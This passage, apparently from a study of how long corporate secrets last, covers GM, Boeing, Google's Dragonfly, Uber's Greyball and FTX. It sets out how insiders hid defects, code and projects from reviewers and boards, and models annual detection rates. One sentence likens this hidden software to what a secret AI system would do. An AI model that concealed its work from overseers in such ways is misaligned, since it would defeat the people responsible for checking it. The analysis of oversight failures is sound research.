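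Whether DeGiorgio was hiding the change is one of the hardest questions in the case. Valukas told the Senate that DeGiorgio had concealed it by keeping the same part number. DeGiorgio also had a reason to hide it, since a new number might have led someone to ask what was wrong with the old switch, which he had approved even though it didn't meet GM's specification. He denied the change more than once, including under oath.

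But the change was not a secret from everyone. GM has admitted that it had a record of it, that other engineers knew about it, and that a note from March 2007 said DeGiorgio had increased the plunger's force. If he meant to hide the change, he did it poorly. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reported that DeGiorgio has said he does not remember authorizing the change or deciding to keep the part number. He may have thought of it as one small fix among hundreds.

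The evidence doesn't settle what he intended in 2006, and the deaths don't establish his motive, since he may not have connected the switch with the airbags. The evidence about his later silence is clearer. In April 2013, the day after a lawyer confronted him with X-rays of both switches, he took two switches apart and saw the difference. By his own account, he told his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to leave it to the legal department. From that day, at least three people at GM knew what the investigators had been trying to find out for over a year.

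### An engineer outside the company

Lance Cooper, the lawyer with the X-rays, represented the parents of Brooke Melton, 29, who died in Georgia in March 2010 when she lost control of her 2005 Cobalt. Cooper hired Mark Hood, an engineer at McSwain Engineering in Florida. Hood could not explain the fault from the old switch alone, so he bought a replacement from a GM dealer for about $30. The new switch had the same part number, but Hood found that its plunger was longer.

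GM's investigators could have made the same comparison at any time. In 2012 they visited a scrapyard, bought fishing scales from a bait shop and measured how little force it took to turn the old switches. But they looked for an explanation on the assumption that GM's records were right, whereas Hood had no reason to trust those records.

People outside GM had found the link to the airbags much earlier. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, a police officer and then a team from Indiana University reported in 2007 that the key's position had probably disabled the airbags. NHTSA missed the defect too, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) criticized how the agency had analyzed the information it was given.

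### When not knowing became concealment

By the spring of 2012 some GM staff, including the safety director and a senior safety lawyer, knew that the ignition switch could disable the airbags. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five working days, but the company took about 20 months.

During that time the staff kept the matter outside the normal recall process because they wanted a complete explanation, enough spare parts and answers to every likely question before they told anyone. In October 2012 GM representatives told NHTSA that they handled safety problems promptly. GM had not told dealers about the defect, and they kept selling used cars with the switch under a GM safety certificate. GM settled the Melton case for $5 million in August 2013 and announced the first recall on February 7, 2014.

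Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, testified that she had heard in December 2013 of an unspecified issue with the Cobalt and learned about the switch on January 31, the day a committee decided on the recall. Valukas found that her predecessors and the general counsel had not known either. Shareholders who later sued the directors said in their *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2015), filed in the Delaware Supreme Court, that the directors learned in February 2014. They also quoted Valukas's finding that no single board committee was responsible for vehicle safety.

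Valukas found no cover-up. He told Congress that he would call it one if someone had deliberately concealed what they knew was safety information, and that he had found nobody who did. A year later GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect and agreed to forfeit $900 million. Prosecutors had charged it with a scheme to conceal the defect from its regulator. This is hard to reconcile with Valukas's conclusion, at least for the last 20 months.

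His ties to GM may be part of the explanation. Insurance Journal noted that he was chairman of Jenner & Block, one of GM's regular law firms, and prosecutors addressed the 2015 agreement to him and two colleagues as GM's lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges." But his findings of fact have held up well, and many were very damaging to GM.

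How long GM concealed the defect depends on which of its acts one counts as concealment.

| Possible start | Date | Time until the first recall |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the weak switch | Early 2002 | About 12 years |
| "Stall" left out of the bulletin | Late 2005 | About 8 years |
| Redesign under the old part number | April 2006 | 7 years 10 months |
| Staff know the switch disables airbags | Spring 2012 | About 20 months |

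The bulletin is the earliest act clearly meant to keep something from the regulator, but it hid only the stalling. Concealment of the deadly part of the defect is well proven only for the 20 months. Before that, GM had mostly failed to find out what some of its own people knew. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have played a part, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

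### What Boeing did not tell the training evaluators

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. Its engines were larger and mounted higher and farther forward than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the plane's nose up in some steep maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots.

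MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again each time the pilots corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots would need to move from the older 737 to the MAX. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive simulator sessions, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required them. Boeing first told the group that MCAS would work only at high speed, in extreme maneuvers that airline pilots would almost never encounter, so the group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

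In 2016 Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, such as those after takeoff. Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, who dealt with the training group, discovered the change in a simulator that November and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not tell the training group about the change, and its July 2017 report did not mention MCAS.

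In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. According to the agreement, other Boeing employees had told a different FAA group, which judged whether the plane was fit to fly, about the extension. So the FAA had the information, but not in the office that needed it for the training decision, which shows that Vaughan's structural secrecy can affect a regulator as well as a company.

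In September 2020, the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee gave a broader account that named five main causes: pressure to keep up with Airbus, faulty design assumptions, a "culture of concealment", conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing's influence over the agency, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee's full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator test whose findings Boeing did not share with the FAA. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic.

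The committee also found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might require more training and make certification harder. This was mild and familiar, but it was planned concealment, and Forkner does not seem to have started it. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but it relies largely on Boeing's own documents.

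Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner, and a Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never properly told him about the extension and that he was a scapegoat. The acquittal is compatible with Boeing's admission that the training group was deceived, because it means that prosecutors did not prove Forkner committed a crime. Like the unnamed supervisors at Volkswagen, Forkner had no say in what his company admitted.

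The case against Boeing continued for years after Forkner's ended. In 2024 the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 Boeing and the department made a new agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Relatives of the victims then asked a federal appeals court to reverse the dismissal.

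### The duty to watch

GM and Boeing are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to monitor the company. This duty dates to a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health care company. Directors can breach it by making no attempt to set up a system that brings them important information, or by having such a system and deliberately ignoring what it shows. Shareholders who sue must prove bad faith, and even serious negligence is not enough.

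GM's shareholders sued the directors over the ignition switch but failed to meet this standard, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in June 2015. The Race to the Bottom's *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts* explains that the shareholders alleged only that GM's reporting system should have passed on more about particular safety problems, not that there was a "total lack of any reporting system". The directors had received papers about quality and had an audit committee responsible for risk. According to JD Supra's *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*, directors are not liable for a system that works badly unless they had some warning of a real and specific problem, a "red flag".

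This standard had an awkward result. GM's managers kept the red flags from the directors, and so also kept the directors safe from liability.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in *In Re General Motors Company* (2016), a day after it took up the case. Strine, one of the five judges, wrote the Blue Bell ruling, *Marchand*, three years later. It let a similar lawsuit go ahead over food safety, the risk on which Blue Bell's whole business depended.

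*Marchand* helped Boeing's shareholders in their suit against the company's directors. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their claim proceed, taking the facts in their complaint as true. She found that before the crashes no board committee, including the audit committee, was responsible for airplane safety. The board set aside no regular time to discuss it. No rule required managers to report to the board on safety, and when they did, they chose what to say and wrote mostly about production and cost. Employees' warnings and complaints reached managers but had no route to the board.

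Zurn also found that the directors had ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash. They first met about it almost four weeks later, on an optional telephone call, and accepted management's assurance that the plane was safe. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so the allegations never went to trial.

GM also lacked most of what Zurn found missing at Boeing. A lawsuit like the one against GM's directors might well survive longer today, although GM's board could still cite its reports on quality.

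A safety committee might not have helped GM's directors find the defect. If a committee had asked for a list of open safety problems in 2005, even an honest list would have omitted the switch, because the engineers had classified the defect as an inconvenience. If it had asked in 2012, the safety director would have had to either report the defect or lie to the board, and people find lying harder than saying nothing.

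Directors would have learned more by asking for facts that don't depend on how managers classify a problem, such as every death in a GM car where the airbags did not inflate, or every case in which outside lawyers warned of punitive damages. A GM engineer tracked such crashes in Cobalts from 2007, and the company's outside lawyers had given such warnings by 2011. At Boeing, similar requests would have turned up little before the first crash, because the evidence consisted of simulator results and messages between pilots. After the crash, the directors could see that something was wrong without a manager's report.

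Delaware law also lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them. The duty to monitor therefore gives a board a strong reason to set up a channel for bad news, but much less reason to doubt what comes through it. The Delaware Court of Chancery narrowed this gap in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). It held in January that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags upward, and in March it dismissed the claims against the company's directors. An officer who withholds a serious warning can now be personally liable for doing so, but shareholders must first discover that the warning existed.

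## Working projects hidden from colleagues: Google, Uber and FTX

Insiders at Google, Uber and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX hid software that did what its makers wanted, as a secret AI system presumably would, whereas GM and Boeing staff kept quiet about things that had gone wrong. Engineers can hardly build software without leaving a record, because a company's code repository, the shared store for its programs, shows who changed what and when, and many colleagues may be able to read it.

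### A search engine for China

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew and publicly objected to the censorship. In 2016 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a few other executives began to discuss going back. Engineers started on a prototype, code-named Dragonfly, in early 2017. It was a phone app that would leave out banned websites, show no results for blacklisted terms such as "human rights", and tie each search to the user's phone number.

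The Intercept, an American news site, exposed Google's Dragonfly project on August 1, 2018, and most of what the public knows about it still comes from that site. Its sources were mainly unnamed employees who disliked the project. Two people gave their names. Yonatan Zunger was a senior engineer who had worked on Dragonfly, and Jack Poulson was a research scientist who had not worked on it but resigned over it. Google confirmed that the project existed but disputed parts of the story.

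Before the leak, Google had briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees about the project, or about 0.35 percent, according to The Intercept (2018). Pichai later told Congress that "over 100 people" had worked on it at one point, while sources quoted by The Intercept (2018) said closer to 300 had helped develop it. Both figures could be right, since people joined and left.

Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, discouraged the teams working on Dragonfly from talking to one another except through his own staff, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Theranos had separated its engineers and chemists in a similar way. Executives often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings. Some employees heard that they could lose their jobs for mentioning it to colleagues outside the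 project.

Google keeps many products confidential before launch, and most employees had no particular right to know about this one. But Google requires its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product, so those teams did have a right to know, and by the company's own rules anyone who kept the facts from them was concealing the project.

### How the reviewers say they were shut out

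Zunger got the job of writing Dragonfly's privacy review in January 2017. He and his colleagues, six to eight people across the privacy and security teams, wanted to check whether the system could keep out hackers and whether users would control their own data. Zunger recalled Beaumont answering, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

The review concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to act as part of their policing and surveillance system, and that the company could hardly refuse their requests. Zunger planned to present the review to Pichai and other leaders. After several postponements, the meeting took place in late June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team, so they missed it. He thought this was deliberate. He had already decided to take a job elsewhere, and he doesn't know what happened to the review after he left.

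Other reviewers approved parts of the code after hearing that it involved no user data, according to The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act Over Company's "Unethical and Unaccountable" China Censorship Plan* (2018). When they looked again after the leak, they found that the system would track users' movements and the links they clicked, and felt their colleagues had purposely misled them.

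The privacy team also didn't know about the data from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. The site sent visitors' searches on to Baidu, Google's main Chinese rival, but Google apparently stored them first. Dragonfly's engineers took sample searches from this data, looked up which websites Google would show for each one, and tested which of those sites China's firewall blocked. This gave them a list of thousands of sites to remove. Privacy staff were supposed to review this kind of work under Google's rules, but they only learned of it from the press.

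Google denied that it had bypassed anyone. In a statement, Google (2018) called the project exploratory and said that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers. It also said that any launch would first require a full privacy review, and that Dragonfly had never got that far. Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy, wrote that she "saw no sidelining whatsoever", according to MacSurfer's copy of a CNET article, *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*. Caesar Sengupta, another executive, also denied it on Twitter, but Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, points out that he did not mention his leading role in the project.

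Some of this fits Zunger's account, since Google did consult him. Adkins's experience contradicts that account more directly, though three other people who had worked on Dragonfly backed it. The lack of a final review is a weaker defense because it doesn't explain why reviewers had received a false description of the code, or why engineers were already using the 265.com data without telling them.

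It is also unclear how exploratory the project was. According to Fortune (2018), Pichai said in October 2018 that Google had "wanted to learn what it would look like" to be in China. But managers had told Dragonfly's staff to prepare for a launch between January and April 2019.

It is unclear what the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, knew about Dragonfly. Pichai, a director, strongly backed the project. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, also a director, told employees after the leak that he had known nothing about it. Beaumont had told Dragonfly's staff that Brin wanted to return to China, but they were not allowed to discuss this with Brin or Pichai. Two of the staff suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's view to reassure them. If so, the rule also made it harder for them to find out.

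### From the leak to the end of the project

The first source told The Intercept that they opposed companies and governments "collaborating in the oppression of their people". Google managers responded to the story by cutting off access to documents about the project, according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). This was too late to stop the leaks, because more insiders were already confirming the plan to Reuters, the *New York Times* and other outlets.

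The code was harder to hide. Poulson explained in The Intercept (2018) that most of Google's source code is open to all its engineers. After the leak, they searched it and shared what they found. Managers had restricted access to much of the Dragonfly code but missed some pieces, including a blacklist of search terms and code to show only Chinese air quality data from an unnamed source.

More than a thousand employees signed a protest letter, KQED reported. They complained that they could not make ethical decisions about their work without knowing what it was for, and asked for ethics reviews that included ordinary staff. Several people resigned. Senators from both parties wrote to Pichai, who did not answer their nine specific questions, according to The Intercept (2018).

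The privacy team had a more direct effect on the work than the people who signed the letter, because it could enforce a rule rather than only ask. Its members confronted the executives in charge, and Google then stopped Dragonfly's engineers from using the 265.com data. The engineers had to use searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead, which differed too much from searches inside China to be of much use. Two insiders quoted in The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) said this had in effect ended the project. It's hard to separate the effect of losing the data from the effects of the public outcry and the Chinese government, which had not yet approved the app.

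In December 2018 managers told Dragonfly's staff that they would move to other work and other budgets. Some employees outside the project didn't believe it was over. According to The Intercept (2019), they counted about 500 changes to its code that month and more than 400 in January and February, and found about 100 people still assigned to its cost center, the budget heading for their costs. These figures are consistent with the project either continuing or winding down, because engineers had instructions to finish what they were doing and the monthly count had varied between about 150 and 500 since August 2017.

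In July 2019 a Google vice president told a Senate hearing about the company's censored search app, "we have terminated that", according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019). Google then said the termination was nothing new. When BuzzFeed News (2019) asked whether Google ruled out a censored search app in the future, a spokesperson said only that it had no plans for one.

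### Uber's false app

Uber often entered cities without permission, and local inspectors would order rides to catch its drivers. Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify these officials and show them a false version of the app that displayed either fake cars or no available cars. Its employees traced credit cards and searched social media for possible inspectors. Gizmodo reported that they also looked up the numbers of the cheapest phones in local shops, because city officials on small budgets tended to buy those.

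The *New York Times* revealed Greyball on March 3, 2017, drawing on interviews with four current and former Uber employees and documents they provided. At least 50 people at the company knew about the tool, and some doubted that it was ethical or legal. The newspaper didn't name the engineers who built it, but reported that Uber's legal department had approved it and that Ryan Graves, a senior executive who sat on the board, knew of it. Greyball was part of a wider program, in use since at least 2014, for blocking people who broke Uber's terms of service. Uber said the program also protected drivers from attackers and competitors.

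The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) is the best record of how Uber used Greyball in a single city. Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014. It tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the city traced to government officials. Between December 5 and 19, it refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. Uber soon suspended its service there, but according to its own records, it left the tags in place until it received a permit in April 2015.

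On the first day, one officer ordered four rides outside a concert hall in half an hour, and all four drivers canceled. The city put this in an affidavit when it took Uber to court that month. The evidence was in a public court file for over two years, but nobody outside Uber could tell it apart from bad luck or nervous drivers until employees explained it.

The city then had to check whether Uber had really stopped. Since April 2015, its inspectors had carried out more than 3,500 checks on taxis and ride-hailing cars, ordering some through the apps and walking up to waiting drivers at the airport. If a company were sending its best drivers to known inspectors, the cars ordered by app should have done better than the ones at the airport. The bureau found no marked difference, though it added that this could not prove the companies had never used such a tool. The comparison is still a good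 outside test because the airport checks did not go through the company's software.

Days after Greyball was exposed, Uber banned its use against local regulators, according to DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017). The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that May. Portland imposed no fines, as Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017) reported.

### FTX's exception for one customer

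Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded FTX in 2019. Bankman-Fried also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm and FTX customer. Most of the evidence about Alameda's privileges on the exchange comes from his criminal trial in October 2023. Wang testified against him, as did Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, and Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda. All three had pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences, but the jury also saw records of the code.

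Ordinary customers could borrow from FTX to make larger bets, but only against assets they had deposited. If a customer deposited $1 million and lost most of it, the software was supposed to sell what remained before the account fell below zero. From July 2019, a setting called "allow_negative" let Alameda's balance go below zero. FTX also exempted Alameda from the automatic sales and eventually gave it a credit limit of $65 billion, which was effectively unlimited. The money Alameda withdrew beyond its own balance came from other customers, and by November 2022 it owed them about $8 billion.

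On the day FTX added the setting to its code, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". Wang testified that he later found Alameda's account about $200 million below zero, when FTX had earned only about $150 million in revenue. Bankman-Fried told him this was fine because Alameda also held a large amount of FTT, a digital token FTX had created. Bankman-Fried testified that he had not known how the setting worked. The jury convicted him on all seven counts, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

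The code contained other evidence. FTX's website displayed the size of a fund meant to protect customers from one another's losses. Wang testified that the number was fake and that a program increased it each day by an amount based on trading volume and a random number.

More people could read the code than understood what it meant. Adam Yedidia, a developer who was friends with Bankman-Fried in college, learned about the $8 billion debt in mid-2022, after working on a bug in the software that tracked it. He asked Bankman-Fried whether things were all right and got a worried answer. But he stayed until November, when he heard that Alameda had used customers' deposits to repay its lenders.

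Employees of LedgerX, an American exchange that FTX had bought, came closer to exposing the exemption itself. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that they had found it in the code months before the collapse. Their concern reached Singh, who had helped write the exemption, and Alameda kept its privileges.

FTX had no board that could have taken up such a complaint. Matt Huang, whose firm invested in FTX, testified that Bankman-Fried had resisted putting investors on a board. John Ray, who took over the bankrupt company, told the court that many of its entities had never held a board meeting. He also found few lasting records of decisions, because Bankman-Fried often used apps that automatically deleted messages and encouraged employees to do the same.

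Robert Cleary, the examiner in FTX's bankruptcy, reported in May 2024 that the company had paid more than $25 million to settle with people who had raised complaints. He relied largely on investigations by the bankrupt company's own lawyers and advisers. But if the figure is right, complaints reached FTX's leaders, who responded by paying off the people who made them.

On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk described a leaked balance sheet showing that much of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets consisted of FTT. Alameda's wealth therefore depended on confidence in FTX. Four days later, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The exemption in the code did not appear on the balance sheet, and most customers who tried to withdraw their money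 did not know about it.

### Who reads the code

| | Dragonfly | Greyball | FTX's exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders who knew | A few hundred briefed, in separate teams | At least 50 | A handful understood it fully |
| Traces in the company's systems | Code changes, a blacklist, a cost center | Tags on officials' accounts | A named setting, a negative balance |
| Trigger for exposure | An employee went to the press | Current and former employees went to the press | A leaked balance sheet set off a run |
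| Time until exposure | Over 18 months | 2 years 3 months from its first use in Portland | 3 years 3 months |

The secret that the fewest people understood lasted longest. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the people at FTX who understood the exemption also risked prison by revealing it.

Nobody exposed any of the three secrets by coming across it in the code. Dragonfly's engineers made at least 150 or so changes a month from August 2017, or roughly 1,800 in the year before the leak. Some of that code was open to thousands of colleagues who, as far as is known, did not notice it before the leak. Once the leak gave them a name and a subject to search for, they checked the story against the code and quickly found the blacklist. In Pozen's terms, the leak had turned a deep secret into a shallow one.

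Assigning someone to review a project helps only if that person can check what they are told. Google's privacy reviewers approved parts of Dragonfly's code based on a false description. At FTX, the LedgerX employees read the code correctly, but their warning went to one of the people who had written that code. Uber's lawyers knew what Greyball was for and allowed it.

Directors who can't read code can still ask the privacy, security and legal reviewers whether anyone has kept them out of a project. They can also compare the list of projects that spend money with the list of projects that have been reviewed. A project missing from the second list doesn't prove concealment, because it may be an early experiment that hasn't reached review yet, as Google said of Dragonfly. But a director who had asked Zunger in July 2017 whether he had been kept out of a project would have heard about the meeting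 he missed, more than a year before the public learned of Dragonfly. At Uber, the same question would have revealed nothing, because the legal department had already approved the tool.

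## How long concealment lasts and how much is never found

The secrets in the cases so far lasted from about 14 months to more than nine years. Two Japanese companies, Olympus and Daihatsu, kept theirs even longer. The table orders all eleven by length, using the same four dates for each.

| Case | Start | First objection inside | First sign outside | Public exposure | Start to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
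| Enron's Raptors | About August 2000 | September 2000 | September 2000 | October 2001 | 1 year 2 months |
| Google's Dragonfly | Early 2017 | By June 2017 | None before exposure | August 2018 | Over 18 months |
| GM's ignition switch | Spring 2012 | 2005 | 2007 | February 2014 | About 20 months |
| Boeing's MCAS | November 2016 | Not known | October 2018 | November 2018 | 2 years |
| Theranos | August 2013 | About August 2013 | Late 2013 | October 2015 | 2 years 2 months |
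| Uber's Greyball (Portland) | December 2014 | Not known | December 2014 | March 2017 | 2 years 3 months |
| FTX's exemption | July 2019 | 2022 | November 2022 | November 2022 | 3 years 3 months |
| Enron's Chewco | November 1997 | Not known | None before exposure | November 2001 | 4 years |
| Volkswagen's 2.0-liter cars | May 2006 | November 2006 | March 2014 | September 2015 | 9 years 4 months |
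| Olympus's losses | 1998 or earlier | 2009 | Summer 2011 | November 2011 | 13 years or more |
| Daihatsu's safety tests | 1989 | Not known | None before exposure | April 2023 | About 34 years |

Some of these durations depend on which dates are chosen. GM's row covers only the well-proven 20 months, not the eight years since the dealer bulletin. Boeing's row starts when Forkner learned that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and ends when Boeing told airlines about the software after the first crash. Starting Boeing's row from the 2013 minutes instead would add about three years or more.

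Six of the eleven secrets came out within two years and three months. The longer ones differed mostly in how much time passed before outsiders could see that anything was wrong. Volkswagen kept its software secret for almost eight years before a road test contradicted the company, and for another 18 months after that. Except for GM's, no secret in the table lasted much more than two years after the first sign appeared. Outsiders' reports about GM's airbags had no effect for about seven years.

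Early objections inside the company had no such effect. Volkswagen's secret outlived the first one by almost nine years.

The number of people who knew doesn't explain how long the secrets lasted either. A handful of people at FTX kept theirs twice as long as a few hundred at Google, but Volkswagen's lasted longer than both, even though many engineers knew. It seems to matter more whether something outside the keepers' control repeatedly threatened to expose the secret. The Raptors needed a high stock price, FTX needed customers not to withdraw their money, and Theranos had to report results to doctors who could see that some were absurd. Volkswagen's software only had to pass a test that it could recognize, and Chewco's true ownership didn't affect anyone's daily work.

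### Olympus and Daihatsu

Olympus, which makes cameras and medical equipment, began speculating with its spare money in 1985. By the late 1990s it had nearly ¥100 billion in unrealized losses, according to The Japan Times' *Olympus must clean up its act* (2011). In 2000 a new Japanese accounting rule required companies to report such investments at market value. Olympus avoided this by selling them at their original purchase price to funds it controlled. It financed the purchases, partly by pledging its bank deposits and government bonds as security for loans to the funds, as a diagram in the Financial Services Agency's *Overview of the Loss Separation Scheme* (2012) shows. Another rule change would have brought the funds into Olympus's accounts from 2007. *The Olympus Scandal and Corporate Governance Reform* (Aronson, 2012) explains that the company then paid far too much for three Japanese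 businesses and a British one, and the excess was used to cover the losses.

Three Olympus presidents in a row knew about the losses and oversaw the concealment, and all three came from the same small investment office in the finance department. They told the board nothing about the losses, and the board approved one part of the scheme in 15 minutes, the Jamaica Observer (2011) reported. Olympus could afford to carry the losses for years because its main business was very profitable, with about 70 percent of the world market for endoscopes. An investigating panel blamed "external players who advised, helped and assisted in the concealment", as quoted in Insurance Journal. American prosecutors alleged that one of them, a former banker, received more than $10 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Bank Executive Arrested For Assisting Olympus Corporation* (2012). Olympus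 replaced its auditor when the auditor objected to the Japanese acquisitions.

In April 2011 Olympus appointed a president from outside this circle, Michael Woodford, who had worked for the company in England for 30 years. That summer a small magazine, *Facta*, published an article about large losses on the acquisitions. Woodford looked into them and wrote to the chairman on October 11 in a letter titled *Serious Governance Concerns Relating to the Company's M&A Activities* (2011). The board dismissed him three days later, and on November 8 Olympus admitted that it had hidden losses. The panel found 13 years of false accounting, while Aronson counts more than 20 years of concealment. The old accounting rule, which let companies carry a bad investment at cost, may partly explain the difference.

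Daihatsu, a maker of small cars that belongs to Toyota, falsified safety tests over an even longer period. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, it admitted rigging side-collision tests for about 88,000 cars. That December, an independent committee reported 174 more irregularities, the oldest from 1989. In some crash tests, for example, staff had set off an airbag with a timer instead of the car's own sensor. The committee blamed very tight development schedules and a testing operation that managers elsewhere in the company hardly checked. Most of the cars met the standards when Daihatsu and the authorities checked them again, so accidents on the road gave nobody a reason to doubt the paperwork. This probably helped the fraud go unnoticed. The oldest false test came 34 years before the admission, but this was not a single continuous plot, and the cases became much more common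 after 2014.

### Most workplace fraud is shorter

Famous cases are a poor guide to how long fraud usually lasts, because frauds caught early seldom become famous. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases from the people who investigated them. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months. A third of the frauds came to light within six months, and 5 percent lasted more than five years.

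In 90 percent of these cases somebody stole or misused the employer's assets, and the median loss was only $104,000. As the victim, the employer had good reason to look for the missing money. Volkswagen's engineers took nothing from the company, and their secret let it sell cars, so nobody there had a loss to trace.

Two groups of frauds in the data are more like the cases in the table. Frauds that involved false financial statements, 6 percent of the total, lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees, perhaps because fewer people can question what an executive does. The 24- and 23-month figures are close to the 27-month median of the eleven cases in the table, but that could be a coincidence because the eleven aren't a random sample.

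### The yearly chance of getting caught

In a price-fixing cartel, competitors secretly agree to keep their prices high. The companies gain from the secret, as Volkswagen did, and people at several of them have to keep it. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used data on how long American cartels lasted to estimate that the chance of federal authorities indicting a cartel in a given year was at most 13 to 17 percent.

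Such a figure can be used to calculate how long a secret is likely to last. The *annual detection rate*, *p*, is the chance that a matter still hidden at the start of a year comes out during that year. If *p* never changes, a secret survives one year with probability 1 − *p*, two years with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To get the average life, add up the chances that the secret is still alive at the start of each year:

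1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³ + … = 1/*p*

This counts the year of exposure as a full year. If *p* is 15 percent, secrets last 6.7 years on average. Half would be exposed after a little over four years, but the few that last for decades raise the average.

| Annual detection rate | Still hidden after 3 years | Still hidden after 9 years | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 86 percent | 63 percent | 20 years |
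| 13 percent | 66 percent | 29 percent | 7.7 years |
| 15 percent | 61 percent | 23 percent | 6.7 years |
| 17 percent | 57 percent | 19 percent | 5.9 years |

If 15 percent of the remaining secrets came out each year, almost one in four would last nine years, as Volkswagen's did, so its case would not be unusual. Among ACFE's cases, 56 percent came out within a year. If that rate held every year, only about one secret in 1,600 would last nine years. So whether Volkswagen's case looks unusual depends almost entirely on which group one compares it with.

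Harrington and Wei point out in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (2017) that Bryant and Eckard's 15 percent is the chance that a cartel ends either because the authorities catch it or because its members fall out. The chance of getting caught could be anything up to that figure, since how long cartels last isn't enough to separate the two causes. Studies of fines and of leniency for confessing firms had used 15 percent as the chance of getting caught, a mistake Harrington admits he also made.

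Suppose 15 percent of cartels end each year. If the authorities catch all of those, no cartel escapes in the long run. If they catch 5 percent a year and another 10 percent fall apart unnoticed, two-thirds of all cartels are never caught. In this simple model, the cartels that are caught last equally long on average in both cases, so we can't use their duration to estimate how many were never caught.

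A secret inside a single company can also end without being discovered, so it has no date of exposure. For example, a trader may win back a hidden loss, or engineers may abandon an unapproved project before anyone asks about it.

### Why the rate is unlikely to be constant

A constant rate of discovery fits ACFE's figures badly. The middle column gives the share of ACFE's cases that were still hidden after each year. The last column gives the share that would still be hidden if 56 percent of the remaining frauds came out every year, as in the first.

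| Time since the fraud began | Share still hidden | Share expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44 percent | 44 percent |
| 2 years | 22 percent | 19 percent |
| 3 years | 13 percent | 9 percent |
| 4 years | 9 percent | 4 percent |
| 5 years | 5 percent | 2 percent |

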